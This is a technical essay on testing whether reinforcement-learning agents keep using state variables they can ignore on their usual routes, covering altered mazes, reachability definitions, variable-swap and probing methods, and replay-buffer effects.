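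In the Frozen T-Maze, an agent that picks a goal at random and heads straight for it earns slightly less than zero on average, so only a return clearly above zero shows that an agent is using the signal. The threshold is also zero in Key2Door with the sequel's rewards, because an agent can't earn a positive return without fetching the key. In Diversion, if the red cell is where the diagram suggests, an agent that always goes right never reaches the goal once the sign is in place, so a positive return then means that the agent responds to its row.

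Suau and colleagues have separate evidence for the T-maze that doesn't depend on the height of the curve. Swapping the signal in the network's input strongly affected the PPO policy's choice near the end of the upper path after 10,000 training steps, but no longer did after 100,000. This is consistent with the agent learning to use the signal and later losing that ability.

Experimenters commonly train an agent until its score stops improving, and often for a while longer to be safe. In these mazes, the agent got worse at the other route during that extra training. Someone who tested only the final policy would see it fail on that route but wouldn't know that an earlier version had done better.

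### Building such a test in a new environment

In all three mazes, the task depends on a variable that the agent can ignore on its usual route, and a small change makes that variable necessary. The same design works in other environments. A made-up example is a robot that waters the plants in a greenhouse. It starts each day at a tap outside, fills its can, goes in and waters the plants. It has a sensor that measures how full the can is.

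1. Train the agent until its policy settles, and record the trajectories it follows.

2. Look along those trajectories for a variable that never changes, like the row in Diversion, or one that the agent could work out from something else, like the colour in the T-maze. Whenever the robot arrives at the first plant, its can is full. At that point it could ignore the sensor.

3. Check that the variable matters to the task. If the best action is the same whatever its value, the agent loses nothing by ignoring it. The water level passes this check, because a robot with an empty can should go back to the tap.

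4. Find the smallest change that puts the agent in a familiar place with the other value of the variable. The robot could start the day next to the first plant with an empty can, much as the agent in Key2Door starts next to the door without the key. A leak in the can would also work, but it changes what happens at every later step and makes a failure harder to interpret. Leave the rewards and the sensors alone, and make sure that the agent could have got into the same situation in the original environment.

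5. Work out what the best policy would earn after the change, and what a purely habitual agent would earn. If the two numbers are close together, the test can't tell the agents apart, and a different change is needed.

6. Run the test at intervals from the beginning of training, with several random seeds, and keep the result of each run as well as the mean. It is tempting to save the version of the agent that did best in the altered environment. But anyone who does this has used the altered environment to choose the agent, and needs a new alteration to find out how good it is.

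## Why the forced route must be possible and probable in the original environment

An agent can fail on a forced route even if it has formed no habit. Suppose someone kept the printer room locked throughout the office robot's training, then unlocked it on the day the corridor closed. If the robot gets lost there, it may simply not know the room. Suau and colleagues therefore say that their changes to the environment should only push the agent onto other trajectories, and that those trajectories must be "both possible and probable in the original environment".

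The forced route must be possible in the original environment so that unfamiliar physics cannot explain a failure. Suppose the floor becomes so slippery that every move carries the robot two cells. The robot then meets sequences of events that no actions in training could have produced, and it may fail because it has never learned how slippery floors work.

The forced route must be probable in the original environment so that missing experience can't explain a failure on it. Suppose the printer room was open all along, but the robot learned its first routes from recordings of people who always took the corridor. The robot could have carried a coffee order through the printer room but almost never did. If it fails there, nobody can tell whether it would have kept the right response, because it had little chance to learn one.

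Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) show in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* that missing experience is a serious rival explanation. They trained DQN agents in a grid of four connected rooms, using 40 starting situations that differed in the agent's position and direction, the goal and the placing of the doorways. They then tested the agents from new positions and directions with the same goals and doorways, so the agents could have reached every test situation during training. The replay buffer held all 500,000 steps of the run, so no agent discarded any data. The agents differed only in how long their random actions took to die out, which ranged from 50,000 steps to the whole run.

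Agents that explored for longer did better from the new positions, although all the agents did about equally well in training. The weaker agents did worse either because they had gathered too little experience away from their usual routes or because that experience made up too small a share of the buffer to have much effect, not because they had discarded anything. Someone who tested only one of these agents could easily have mistaken limited experience for a habit.

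### Probable under which policy?

How probable a route is depends on the policy the agent follows, and Suau and colleagues don't say which policy they mean. They can't mean the final policy, because the test is designed to force the agent onto a route that it almost never takes once trained.

At the other extreme, one could ask whether any policy at all would take the agent there. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make this exact by dividing states with a probability threshold α, a small number close to zero:

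- *On-policy* states are those that the agent encounters with probability greater than α when it follows its own policy π from its usual starting states.
- *Reachable* states are those that the agent would encounter with probability greater than α under at least one policy.
- *Off-policy* states are reachable but not on-policy.
- *Unreachable* states are all the rest.

They illustrate the division with a grid world in which every move takes the agent one column to the right, either straight or diagonally. The agent always starts in the same cell, so no policy can bring it to the corners above and below that cell. An agent placed in the upper corner could still walk to the goal.

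Witty and colleagues require an agent to meet two conditions in each group of states. Its estimate of its future return must be within a small margin δ of its actual return, and its actual return must be within a small margin β of the best possible. A forced route tests only the agent's actual return, and only in the off-policy states it passes through.

They regard performance in unreachable states as the real measure of generalization. An agent may have visited any off-policy state during training without the evaluator knowing, and an agent that had visited them all could do well from a lookup table without generalizing. A forced detour, however, tests whether the agent still has what it had a chance to learn in the environment, so the evaluator wants it to have visited those states before. This makes a failure more informative than a success, since an agent with a complete table would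 pass too.

In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) use a similar division to separate two kinds of generalization. They call a state reachable if some policy has a non-zero probability of encountering it during training. *Reachable generalization* means doing well in test episodes that start in reachable states, and *unreachable generalization* means doing well in those that start elsewhere. In a four-room grid, a new starting cell is reachable because the agent can walk to any free cell, but a new arrangement of doorways is unreachable because the agent can't move them.

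An agent that starts in a reachable state can only move to other reachable states, because whatever it does next could also have happened in training. A policy that acts optimally in every reachable state will therefore pass any test of reachable generalization. Weltevrede and colleagues admit that "generalization" may not be the best word for this, since a policy that had memorized the right action for each reachable state would also pass.

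Both definitions of "reachable" correspond to Suau and colleagues' "possible". The threshold α is slightly stricter, because it excludes events that have a non-zero probability but practically never happen. Neither definition covers "probable", because both require only one policy that reaches the state.

Suppose a room opens only after the agent makes one particular sequence of ten moves. A policy that makes those moves gets in every time, so the room is reachable for any α below 1. An agent that picks among four moves at random gets in about once in a million attempts, so an ordinary training run would probably never include a visit. A test that starts inside the room would therefore use a state that is possible but improbable in the original environment.

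A workable standard for "probable" has to use policies that the agent followed, and its early exploration is the natural choice. The experimenter can log how often the agent enters the relevant situation in each part of training. PPO discards its data after each update, so this log has to be separate from PPO's own storage. If no log exists, a reference policy such as uniformly random movement gives a rough substitute, and either method produces a number that other researchers can check.

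### How often the agent reaches the door without the key

Key2Door is small enough to calculate this number exactly. In the 2025 version, the agent starts in cell 2, and the test starts it in cell 6 without the key. The calculation below is not in Suau's paper, but it closely reproduces his estimates of how often the agent lacks the key in cell 6. It also shows how many episodes pass between such visits.

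Assume the key is in cell 1 and the door is just beyond cell 6. The agent starts one cell from the key and five from the door. Let a be the probability that the agent picks the best action. Without the key, the best action is to go left, so the agent moves left with probability a and right with probability 1 − a.

Let uₖ be the chance that the agent reaches the door before the key when it is k cells to the right of the key. Then u₀ = 0 and u₆ = 1, and for the cells in between

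uₖ = a·uₖ₋₁ + (1 − a)·uₖ₊₁

Rearranging gives uₖ₊₁ − uₖ = r(uₖ − uₖ₋₁), where r = a/(1 − a). Each gap is r times the one before, and the six gaps add up to 1. The agent starts at k = 1, so its chance of reaching the door first is

h = u₁ = 1/(1 + r + r² + r³ + r⁴ + r⁵) = (r − 1)/(r⁶ − 1)

At a = 0.5, r is 1 and the sum gives h = 1/6.

The next step is to count visits to cell 6. On each visit without the key, the agent moves right with probability 1 − a, which ends the episode at the door. Episodes end this way with probability h, so the average number of keyless visits per episode is h/(1 − a). Once the agent has the key, moving right is the best action and each visit ends the episode at the door with probability a, so the average number of visits with the key is (1 − h)/a. Dividing the keyless visits by all visits gives the keyless share.

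| Chance of the best action | Episodes per keyless visit | Keyless share, calculated | Keyless share, published | Return from turning left without the key, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.167 | 0.168 | 0.038 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 0.070 | 0.069 | 0.274 |
| 0.7 | 36 | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.504 |
| 0.8 | 273 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.664 |
| 0.9 | about 6,600 | 0.0001 | 0.000 | 0.759 |

The published shares are estimates from simulated episodes, so small differences are expected. The close match also supports the assumption about the key's location. If the key were in cell 0, a random agent would lack it on 2/7 (28.6%) of its visits to cell 6, far from the published 16.8%.

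Keyless visits drop from one in every 3 episodes to one in about 6,600, a larger change than the share alone suggests, even though the agent still picks the wrong action 10% of the time. To reach cell 6 without the key, the agent must make four more moves to the right than to the left before it steps onto the key, so a single wrong move isn't enough.

Suppose the agent moves at random for 200 episodes and then picks the best action 90% of the time for 10,000 more episodes. If a move into the left-hand wall leaves the agent where it is, a random episode takes about 50 steps and a later one about 9, so the whole run takes nearly 100,000 steps. The agent visits cell 6 without the key about 67 times in the random phase and only once or twice afterward. A replay buffer of 100,000 steps would still hold all of these visits at the end of training, whereas a PPO agent would have discarded the early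 ones long before.

Whether keyless cell 6 counts as on-policy also changes as the agent improves. Replacing the 6 in the formula for h with 5 gives the chance that an episode includes at least one keyless visit, because the agent only has to reach cell 6, not pass through the door. This chance is about 2% at a = 0.7 and 0.3% at a = 0.8, so with α set to 1%, the state is on-policy for the weaker agent and off-policy for the better one. It is reachable throughout, since an agent that always walks right gets there every time. The 2025 test therefore meets both parts of the condition, provided that "probable" refers to early training.

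Visit counts still overstate how useful early experience was. The last column of the table gives the return that Suau calculated for an agent that turns left in cell 6 without the key and then continues with the same policy. Going right there always earns 0. For a random agent, turning left earns only 0.038, because the agent will probably reach the door before it finds the key. The return from turning left reaches 0.759 only once the agent is good at the rest of the task, and by then it hardly ever reaches cell 6 without the key.

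Multiplying the number of keyless visits per episode by this gain gives a rough measure of how strongly the training data favors attending to the key in cell 6. This measure is 0.013 at a = 0.5, rises to 0.033 at 0.6, and falls to about 0.0001 at 0.9. The incentive is therefore strongest when the agent has learned a little but not yet settled, which is consistent with PPO's return in the altered mazes rising before it falls. The match is only rough because the measure ignores how PPO turns its samples into updates.

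### Which of the mazes meet the condition

Diversion meets the condition fairly easily. The bottom row lies directly under the usual route, so an agent that still acts at random will often step into it. The agent needs no memory here, so once the sign pushes it down, it receives exactly the same input as it would in that cell of the original environment.

The Frozen T-Maze needs more care because the agent has a memory. Formally, its state is its whole history, and almost every history is improbable. An agent that picks among four moves at random makes any particular sequence of eight moves about once in 65,000 attempts. If "probable" applied to whole histories, hardly any test in a maze with memory could satisfy the condition. The condition makes sense only for the variables the task needs, which here are the first signal and the current location. An exploring agent is on the lower path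 about as often after a green signal as after a purple one, so the combination of signal and location behind the ice is common early in training.

As Suau and colleagues point out, the trajectories across the ice are feasible in the original maze, but this is true only of the locations. If the agent chose to move right and the ice carried it down, its history pairs that action with an outcome it never has in the original maze. An agent that remembers its actions could react to this mismatch, and a failure might then have nothing to do with the signal.

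Suau and colleagues avoid the problem in their experiments by giving the networks past observations without past actions. This works fully only if the agent also observes the cell in the middle of the slide. Otherwise, its stack of observations shows a two-cell jump in one step, which could never have happened in training.

The 2024 version of Key2Door does not meet the condition if we take it strictly. The agent's state is its history of past locations, and in training every history begins in the leftmost cell. In the test, the agent begins in the second-to-last cell. No policy could have produced such a history in training, so the test starts in an unreachable state by Witty and colleagues' definition.

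A PPO agent that fails this test may have learned to ignore its past locations, or it may fail because it has never seen this kind of history. DQN's success makes the second explanation less likely, since DQN was trained on the same histories and still handled the new one. But the two algorithms learn differently, so this does not settle why PPO failed. Forcing the agent to the right from its usual starting cell, before it has fetched the key, would give it a history that could also have occurred in training. The key bit in the 2025 version also solves the problem, by putting everything the agent needs in the current observation.

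### Is a changed maze still the same task?

Witty and colleagues would object to two of the three mazes on other grounds. They write that changing the transition function is better described as transfer learning, in which an agent applies what it learned in one task to another. A new transition function also changes the optimal values of the actions, so the agent's learned policy may no longer be right even in states it knows well. If only the starting situation changes, the agent can later reach familiar states and use what it learned there. The objection therefore does not apply to Key2Door, where only the starting cell changes.

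Suau and colleagues reply, as they do about the blocked corridor, that the change serves only to select a route that was open all along. But a change made for that purpose can still alter which action is best. A tester can check whether it does by taking a policy that acts optimally from every reachable state of the original environment and running it in the altered one. If the policy still earns the best possible return, or very nearly, the agent had nothing new to learn and the reply holds. If it falls well short, Witty and colleagues are right to call the test transfer learning.

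The ice mostly passes this check. After a green signal, the original optimal policy takes the upper path, slides down, and crosses back to the green goal. An agent that knew about the ice could do better by taking the lower path and letting the ice carry it up, so the optimal values have changed, as Witty and colleagues say. But this saves only two moves, or 0.02 points with the 2025 step penalty, which is far too little to explain a large drop in return.

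The blocked corridor is a worse test. At the entrance, the robot's original policy is to go in, but the barrier now keeps it where it is. If the policy is deterministic and the robot doesn't remember its failed attempt, it will push against the barrier forever. It could know that it should bring coffee and still never reach the printer room. The example works only if the robot turns away from the barrier by itself. An alteration that carries the agent onto the other route, as the ice does, gives a clearer result than one that leaves the agent to find that route.

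The test therefore also requires that, once the alteration has pushed the agent off its usual route, the correct action for an agent with full information is the same as in the original environment.

Diversion may break this requirement in one cell. From the middle of the bottom row, an agent in the original maze can go up immediately or go right first and then up, and the two routes are equally short if the goal is at the end of the top row. If the sign is in the cell directly above, going up immediately takes the agent back to the sign, which sends it down again. An agent that prefers going up could move between these two cells until the episode ends, even though it is using the row bit correctly. Its return would look like a failure, but its path would distinguish it from an agent that ignores its row, which would keep moving right.

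The same ambiguity about what belongs to the environment may explain why *Explore-Go* describes it as unclear how OOT generalization relates to reachable and unreachable generalization. Weltevrede and colleagues repeat this remark in the paper's successor. In their framework, anything that affects the agent's moves and stays fixed during an episode is part of the starting situation. The agent can't create ice, so every state of the icy maze would be unreachable. If we describe the state only by the signal and the location, however, the lower path after a green signal is reachable. Suau and colleagues' condition relies on this description. Leaving out the ice is reasonable as long as the ice doesn't change what the agent should do after the slide.

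### Finding an agent that can pass

An alteration can satisfy all of this and still be too hard for reasons that the designer has overlooked. In the 2024 T-maze, for example, the networks received ten observations, and the agent sees the colour signal only in its first observation. If the ten include the current observation, the signal is available when the agent chooses its tenth move but not its eleventh. The route across the ice takes about ten moves, so one wasted step could remove the signal from the agent's input, however well the agent had learned to use it. Suau's later stack of 30 observations allows many more moves before the signal is lost.

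Researchers can detect such problems by looking for a reference agent that succeeds. It should have the same inputs as the agent under test, train only in the original environment, and still use the information that the other agent may have dropped. In the 2024 experiments, the reference agent is DQN with a large replay buffer. Its success shows that the original environment provided enough experience to solve the altered one.

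Witty and colleagues instead trained a separate benchmark agent on each of their test conditions in a maze video game. These agents earned between 14% and 94% of the ordinary agent's score in the unaltered game, so comparing every test score with the same baseline would be misleading. But a benchmark agent trained in an altered environment shows only that the task can be learned there. An agent trained in the original environment may never have had the chance to learn the same things.

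In a small grid, a planner given the rules can also calculate the best possible return. This is the correct upper limit, but it doesn't show whether a network with limited memory could get near it. If no agent trained in the original environment passes the test, the experimenter should look for a fault in the alteration, the inputs or the amount of exploration before attributing the failure to habit.

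## What a failure shows about the learned state representation

Suppose the altered T-maze is fair and DQN solves it, but PPO slides across the ice and walks to the wrong goal. This result describes PPO's behavior, but Suau and colleagues make a claim about its state representation. They claim that the policy stops using the signal's colour after the first step. Other faults could cause the same error. PPO may never have learned to use the signal in the part of the maze where the slide leaves it. It may still use the signal on its usual route but go wrong because the slide produces inputs it has never received. Or the network's hidden layers may still encode the colour, while the output layer, which computes the action probabilities, ignores it.

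The last possibility is compatible with the claim, because a state representation includes only the information that the policy or value function uses. It matters for repair, though, because retraining the output layer might be enough if the hidden layers still encode the colour. Otherwise, the rest of the network has to learn to encode the colour again.

Three measurements can help separate these explanations. The table shows what each explanation would lead us to expect.

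| Explanation | Return in the altered maze during training | Effect of swapping the signal in the input | Colour readable from hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never learned to use the signal off its route | Never clearly above zero | Never large near the goals | Perhaps |
| The slide itself causes the error | Low throughout | Large near the goals | Yes |
| The policy stopped using the colour, but hidden layers keep it | Rises, then falls | Large at first, then fades | Yes |
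| The whole network dropped the colour | Rises, then falls | Large at first, then fades | No |

### How the variable-swap test works

The variable-swap test changes one variable in the agent's input and measures how much its action probabilities move. In the T-maze it works like this:

1. Take the stack of observations that the agent has when it reaches a particular cell.
2. Make a copy and change the signal from green to purple, leaving everything else alone.
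3. Feed both versions to the policy network and record the two sets of action probabilities.
4. Calculate how far apart they are, and repeat this for the other cells and for copies of the policy saved at different points in training.

The agent doesn't have to go anywhere during the test, and there is no ice. Unfamiliar physics therefore can't explain the result.

The usual measure of the difference is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If p(a) is the probability of action a with the original input and q(a) is its probability with the swapped input, then

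D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)], summing over all actions a

The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Take a made-up agent at the end of the upper path that can either enter the green goal or turn down toward the purple one. With a green signal, it enters the green goal with probability 0.9. If the swap to purple lowers this to 0.1, the divergence is

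0.9 ln (0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln (0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76

If the swap lowers it only to 0.89, the divergence is about 0.0005, and the agent will go to the green goal almost regardless of the signal.

The size of the divergence doesn't always match its practical importance. A swap that moves the probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.999 and 0.001 gives a divergence of 0.37, but the agent still prefers the same action. Moving them from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.45 and 0.55 gives only 0.02, yet reverses the preference. Anyone who runs the test should therefore record the most likely action before and after the swap. They should also state which distribution comes first in the formula, because exchanging p and q usually changes the result.

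### The signal gains and loses influence in the T-maze

Suau and colleagues ran this test on PPO agents in the Frozen T-Maze after 0, 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 training steps. They plotted the divergence in each cell on heatmaps, leaving out the two goals, where the agent takes no action. They made a second set of heatmaps for the opposite swap, from purple to green.

Before training, the signal had almost no influence anywhere, with divergences on the order of 10⁻⁶. In the top right cell, where the agent has to choose between the goals, swapping green for purple had a strong effect after 10,000 steps, a weaker one after 30,000 and none after 100,000. Meanwhile, the signal's influence in the starting cell kept growing.

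The effect at 10,000 steps is evidence that the agent had learned to use the signal near the goals. The effect later disappeared in a test without ice, which suggests that the slide alone doesn't explain the failure. As a check on the method, the swap still had a strong effect in the starting cell at the end of training, so the network was receiving the signal and could respond to it.

The final pattern is the one that the theory of policy confounding predicts for an agent with two separate routes.

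The top right cell is also more informative than the cells before it. Halfway along the upper path, moving right is reasonable after either colour, because the agent can still cross to the other side later. An agent that remembers the signal perfectly could therefore show no divergence there. A small divergence is evidence of a habit only where the correct action depends on the variable.

### Agents trained on Q-values and on advantages

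In the follow-up paper, Suau used the same kind of test to compare PPO agents trained on Q-values with PPO agents trained on *advantages*. An advantage is the Q-value minus the average return the agent expects in its situation. Suau argues that this subtraction keeps the most common situations from dominating the updates.

| Environment | Variable swapped | Training steps at each test | Agents trained on Q-values | Agents trained on advantages |
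|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key2Door | Whether the agent has the key | 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 | Rely less on the key bit | Rely more on the key bit |
| Frozen T-Maze | Colour of the first signal | 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 | Largely ignore the signal after 100,000 steps, except at the start | Use the signal throughout the maze |
| Diversion | Row | 3,000, 10,000 and 20,000 | Ignore the row after 10,000 steps | Still use the row |

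For the T-maze, Suau averaged the divergence in each cell over 100 evaluation episodes, so the heatmaps also reflected the agents' routes. By the end of training, the Q-value agent always took the top path after green and the bottom path after purple. The advantage agent kept using a variety of routes, with no strong preference among them.

This difference complicates the comparison, because an agent whose routes overlap still needs the signal. The advantage agent may have kept the signal because its behavior made it necessary, rather than because training on advantages protects variables that have become redundant. The signal would help it cross the ice in either case, but if its behavior was the reason, an agent that later settled on two separate routes might still lose the signal.

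Diversion and Key2Door are better evidence on this point because each has only one shortest route. In Diversion, that route makes the row bit redundant, yet the advantage agents kept using the bit. But occasional random moves may still have given them examples from the bottom row. Suau could check this by reporting how often each group of agents visited the bottom row late in training.

### When the swapped input could never occur

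A network's response to an input is evidence of a bad habit only if that input can occur. In the T-maze, the swapped input can occur, because an agent can see purple and then take the upper path. In Diversion, swapping the row bit gives the input for the cell directly above or below the agent, which is also a real position.

Key2Door needs more care because swapping the key bit can produce a state that no policy could reach in training. The published visit frequencies suggest that the key is in cell 1. If it is, and the agent picks it up on arrival, an agent that starts in cell 2 can never be in cell 0 or 1 without the key, so swapping the bit in those cells would produce such a state. The swap is meaningful in cell 6, where an exploring agent sometimes arrives without the key and should turn back.

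Related inputs also have to change together. Suppose the greenhouse robot can sense both the water level in its watering can and the can's weight. If a tester changes the level from full to empty but leaves the weight the same, the inputs describe an empty can that weighs as much as a full one, which is impossible. If the robot keeps watering, it may just be relying on the weight.

Memory can hide information in a similar way. The agent in the T-maze has a stack of past locations as well as the signal. Because it usually goes up after green and down after purple, it could in principle work out the colour from the first cell it entered. Swapping the signal near the goals would not affect an agent that did this. But if the ice then carried it to the lower path, it could still tell from its earlier locations that it should go back to the green goal.

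### Looking for the colour in hidden layers

The swap test measures the policy's output, so it can't distinguish a network that has dropped the colour from one that encodes it without using it. It also doesn't measure the value function, which PPO learns alongside the policy. Researchers often examine a network's hidden layers with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a variable from a layer's activity. Neither Suau and colleagues nor Suau, writing alone, probed the hidden layers of their maze agents, but recent work on other agents shows how such a probe could go wrong.

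The trained agent's ordinary episodes would be the wrong data for a colour probe, because path and colour always match in them. The probe could identify the colour perfectly from a network that encodes only location. The researcher needs inputs in which path and colour don't match, such as the swapped stacks or observations from an agent that moves at random.

Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, uses both kinds of data for this reason. His agents help choose a sequence of symbols, each of which changes a hidden state according to fixed rules. In one task, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The agent sees every symbol, chooses about half of them, and earns a reward only if the final state is an accepted one. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, tracked the state perfectly when Allchin trained it on the correct answers.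 He could therefore rule out a lack of capacity as the cause if the same kind of network failed to track the state after reinforcement learning.

Allchin separates a *perception gap*, in which the trained network doesn't encode a state it could represent, from a *planning gap*, in which the state can be read from the network but the reward remains low. He tested 103 tasks in which no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. Agents failed the state probe on 86 of them, where they usually earned low reward and rarely earned high reward.

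This may not mean that habits like the one in the T-maze are rare too. In Allchin's tasks, the environment chose about half of the symbols at random, so his agents could never settle into one fixed sequence. An agent in a deterministic maze has much more opportunity to stop using the state while its reward stays high.

A successful probe doesn't show that training taught the network to store a variable. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) includes an untrained network as a control, and in a memory task, probes identified the cue from that network's memory with scores of 0.94 to 1.00. Recurrent connections can carry traces of earlier inputs even when their weights are random. In the T-maze, the swap had almost no effect before training, but a probe might well have found the signal in the network even then.

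Another common control is a probe on the raw observation. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses one for an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, to check whether the agent or the probe had worked out the agent's future moves. This control would be less helpful for Suau and colleagues' T-maze agents, because their stacked observations contain the signal directly. It would be more useful to compare the same hidden layer after 10,000 and 100,000 steps, using the same test inputs.

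Researchers should also fit a new probe at each point they compare. *ALER* (2026) does this at several positions along the corridors of a long T-maze, and also tests the probe from the first position at all the others. If a new probe can read the cue but the old one can't, the network still holds the cue in a different form. In another T-maze task, which combines several rules about how to turn, the initial cue could be decoded from one part of the agent's internal state with a score of 0.99, but the required turn with a score of only 0.63. An agent can therefore remember the cue without clearly representing where to go.

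### Testing whether the network uses what it encodes

Even a variable that the network learned in training may have no effect on the agent's choices. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines networks with two internal states that solve mazes and Sudoku puzzles. Probes could read task variables from both states, even where changing the states directly showed that the two had different roles. Testing whether the agent uses a variable requires changing the hidden activity and checking whether the behavior changes with it.

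*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports such an intervention. Agents that started an episode as usual typically took about 250 steps to settle on a solution. Agents given a memory state saved after an agent had already settled took about 50. Randomizing only the parts of that state that an earlier analysis had singled out brought the time back to about 250 steps, so those parts mattered to the agent's behavior.

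Allchin applies a more targeted version to a single variable. He changes the network's activity in the direction that the probe associates with a different state and checks whether the agent's preferred action changes as it should under the task's rules. He compares this with an equally large change in a random direction, because any large enough disturbance might alter the action. In the T-maze, an experimenter could change the encoded colour from green to purple in each hidden layer in turn. If changing a late layer affects the agent's choice of goal but changing an early one doesn't, the information is probably getting lost between them.

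### When the detour damages the memory

An agent with a recurrent network may remember the signal until the detour begins, then lose it because the inputs along the detour are unfamiliar. The failure would then show that its memory is fragile, not that it routinely discards the signal. Suau and colleagues' agents are less prone to this problem because their stack keeps exact copies of recent observations.

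*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tests for this kind of damage in simulated drones. A supervisor briefly takes over the steering and then hands it back. During the interruption, the drone's network continues to receive observations and update its memory, but the supervisor's actions replace its own. The interruption changes both the drone's position and its memory, and either change could make it fly worse afterwards.

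To separate the two, Conrad and colleagues run an interrupted flight and an uninterrupted one from identical starting conditions. A third flight follows the uninterrupted path until the supervisor would have handed back control. At that point, they replace the drone's memory with the one from the interrupted flight. If the drone then flies worse than it did in the uninterrupted flight, the memory must be responsible, because everything outside the network is the same.

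Interruptions made task variables harder to read from the drone's memory and increased the risk of collision after control was handed back. Conrad and colleagues suggest that the altered memory prolongs the problem by changing the drone's actions, which change its flight path and, in turn, its memory. Their standard recurrent agent had experienced interruptions in training, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the problem.

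A similar transplant would work for a recurrent agent in the T-maze. The experimenter could let the agent slide from the upper path to the lower one after a green signal, then replace its memory with one saved just before the slide. If the agent crosses back to the green goal, the slide had damaged its memory. If it still goes to the purple goal, it had probably stopped using the colour earlier.

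### A learned model that works best for its own policy

An agent's model of its environment can depend on routine just as its policy can. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level, learns a model that predicts rewards, values and its own choice of actions, and plans by searching through that model. The model does not predict what the program will observe next. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examines how accurate the model is for policies other than MuZero's own.

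They trained 30 agents on each of two control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They listed every possible eight-step sequence of actions in Cart Pole, and every four-step sequence in the other two, starting from states the agents ordinarily visited. They then compared the discounted reward the model predicted for each sequence with what the real environment would have given.

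MuZero's model made larger errors on action sequences that the agent was less likely to choose. This held in all three environments and seemed to become more pronounced with training. In a second experiment, He and colleagues used models saved at various stages of training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies that the agent learned later.

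This weakness is normally much less visible in MuZero because its policy steers the search toward familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. When He and colleagues removed this guidance, searching with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search with a perfect model.

These results are consistent with a representation that is sufficient only under the agent's own policy, but they don't show that the models had dropped a necessary variable. The models may have kept every necessary variable and had too little data to predict what unusual actions would do. Training on stored experience from earlier policies did not by itself make MuZero's model reliable away from its current policy.

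### Two branches that look alike until the agent tries something new

In the toy maze from *Deep SPI*, by contrast, two cells did merge inside a PPO network. They lie at the ends of two branches. Chance sends the agent into the top branch with probability 1 − ε and into the bottom branch with the small probability ε. Each branch is a corridor of n = 5 cells, and the last cell offers a choice:

| Action in the last cell | Reward in the top branch | Reward in the bottom branch |
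|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | +1 |
| Up | n/γⁿ | −(2 − ε)n/(εγⁿ) |

The factor γⁿ offsets the discounting along the corridor. If the agent goes up in both branches, this last move is worth on average

(1 − ε)n − ε(2 − ε)n/ε = −n

or −5, which more than cancels the rewards from the corridor. This is why an agent that can't tell the branches apart does best to go right in both, for a return of about 4.8 instead of 8.

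While the agent always goes right, the two last cells have the same value, so its rewards don't train the network to distinguish them. The experimenters measured the distance between the network's internal representations of the two cells and found that it had merged them.

The PPO agent in the T-maze stops visiting the upper path after a purple signal. In the toy maze, by contrast, chance keeps sending the agent into both branches, but it has little experience of going up at the end of them. A π-Markov representation may leave out information that matters only for untried actions, as well as information that matters only in unvisited states.

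The variable-swap test would miss this merger. An agent that goes right in both cells still goes right when the tester swaps top for bottom, whether or not its network distinguishes them. The distance between the network's internal representations of the two cells reveals the merger before the agent has any reason to act differently in them.

### What passing one forced route proves

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) gives a formal reason why success can be evidence about an agent's memory. It considers an agent that has to act well in several environments, called domains. Theorem 1 shows that if two domains require different actions in the same state, the memory of an agent that is near-optimal in both must distinguish them there. Similarly, an agent that reliably reaches the right goal from the same cell after either colour must have some information about the colour.

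An agent can have that information without remembering the signal itself. The agent that works out the colour from the first cell it entered would pass the ice test, although its representation isn't Markov. But if a gust of wind pushed it up at the first step after a purple signal, it would infer green from its earlier locations and go to the wrong goal. An agent that remembers the signal would pass both tests.

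One forced route covers only a few of the states and actions that a Markov representation has to handle. The swap test would have found this weakness without the wind, because changing the signal near the goals would not have changed the agent's choice. But that test, too, covers only the variables and cells that the tester thinks to examine. Accordingly, Suau does not claim that training on advantages guarantees a causal representation, although his advantage agents did well in all three altered mazes.

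## Which training choices keep an agent able to leave its route

A PPO agent fails in the altered mazes because its later training batches contain almost no cases in which the signal, the row or the key matters. Some training choices keep such cases in the batches, such as the larger replay buffer, continued exploration and random noise that Suau and colleagues tried in 2024. Others leave the data unchanged and adjust how much each sample changes the network, which Suau examined in the sequel.

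### Keeping old experience in the replay buffer

DQN can learn from old steps because what a step teaches it doesn't depend on the policy that took that step. A stored step consists of a state s, an action a, the reward r and the next state s′. DQN moves its estimate Q(s, a) toward the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′), taking the maximum over the next actions a′

The environment determines r and s′, and the maximum comes from the current network. A step the agent took early in training, when it acted poorly, is therefore still good evidence of what that action does.

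Suau and colleagues also trained DQN in the Frozen T-Maze with a replay buffer of 10,000 steps instead of 100,000, and its return in the altered maze was lower. Buffer size affected DQN's results in Key2Door and Diversion too.

The exploration schedule explains the difference. The share of random actions started at 100% and reached zero after 20,000 steps, so from step 30,000 onward the small buffer held nothing from the exploration phase. The large buffer still held every step of that phase when the run ended at 100,000 steps. If the share fell steadily, about one in ten of the actions in the large buffer was random.

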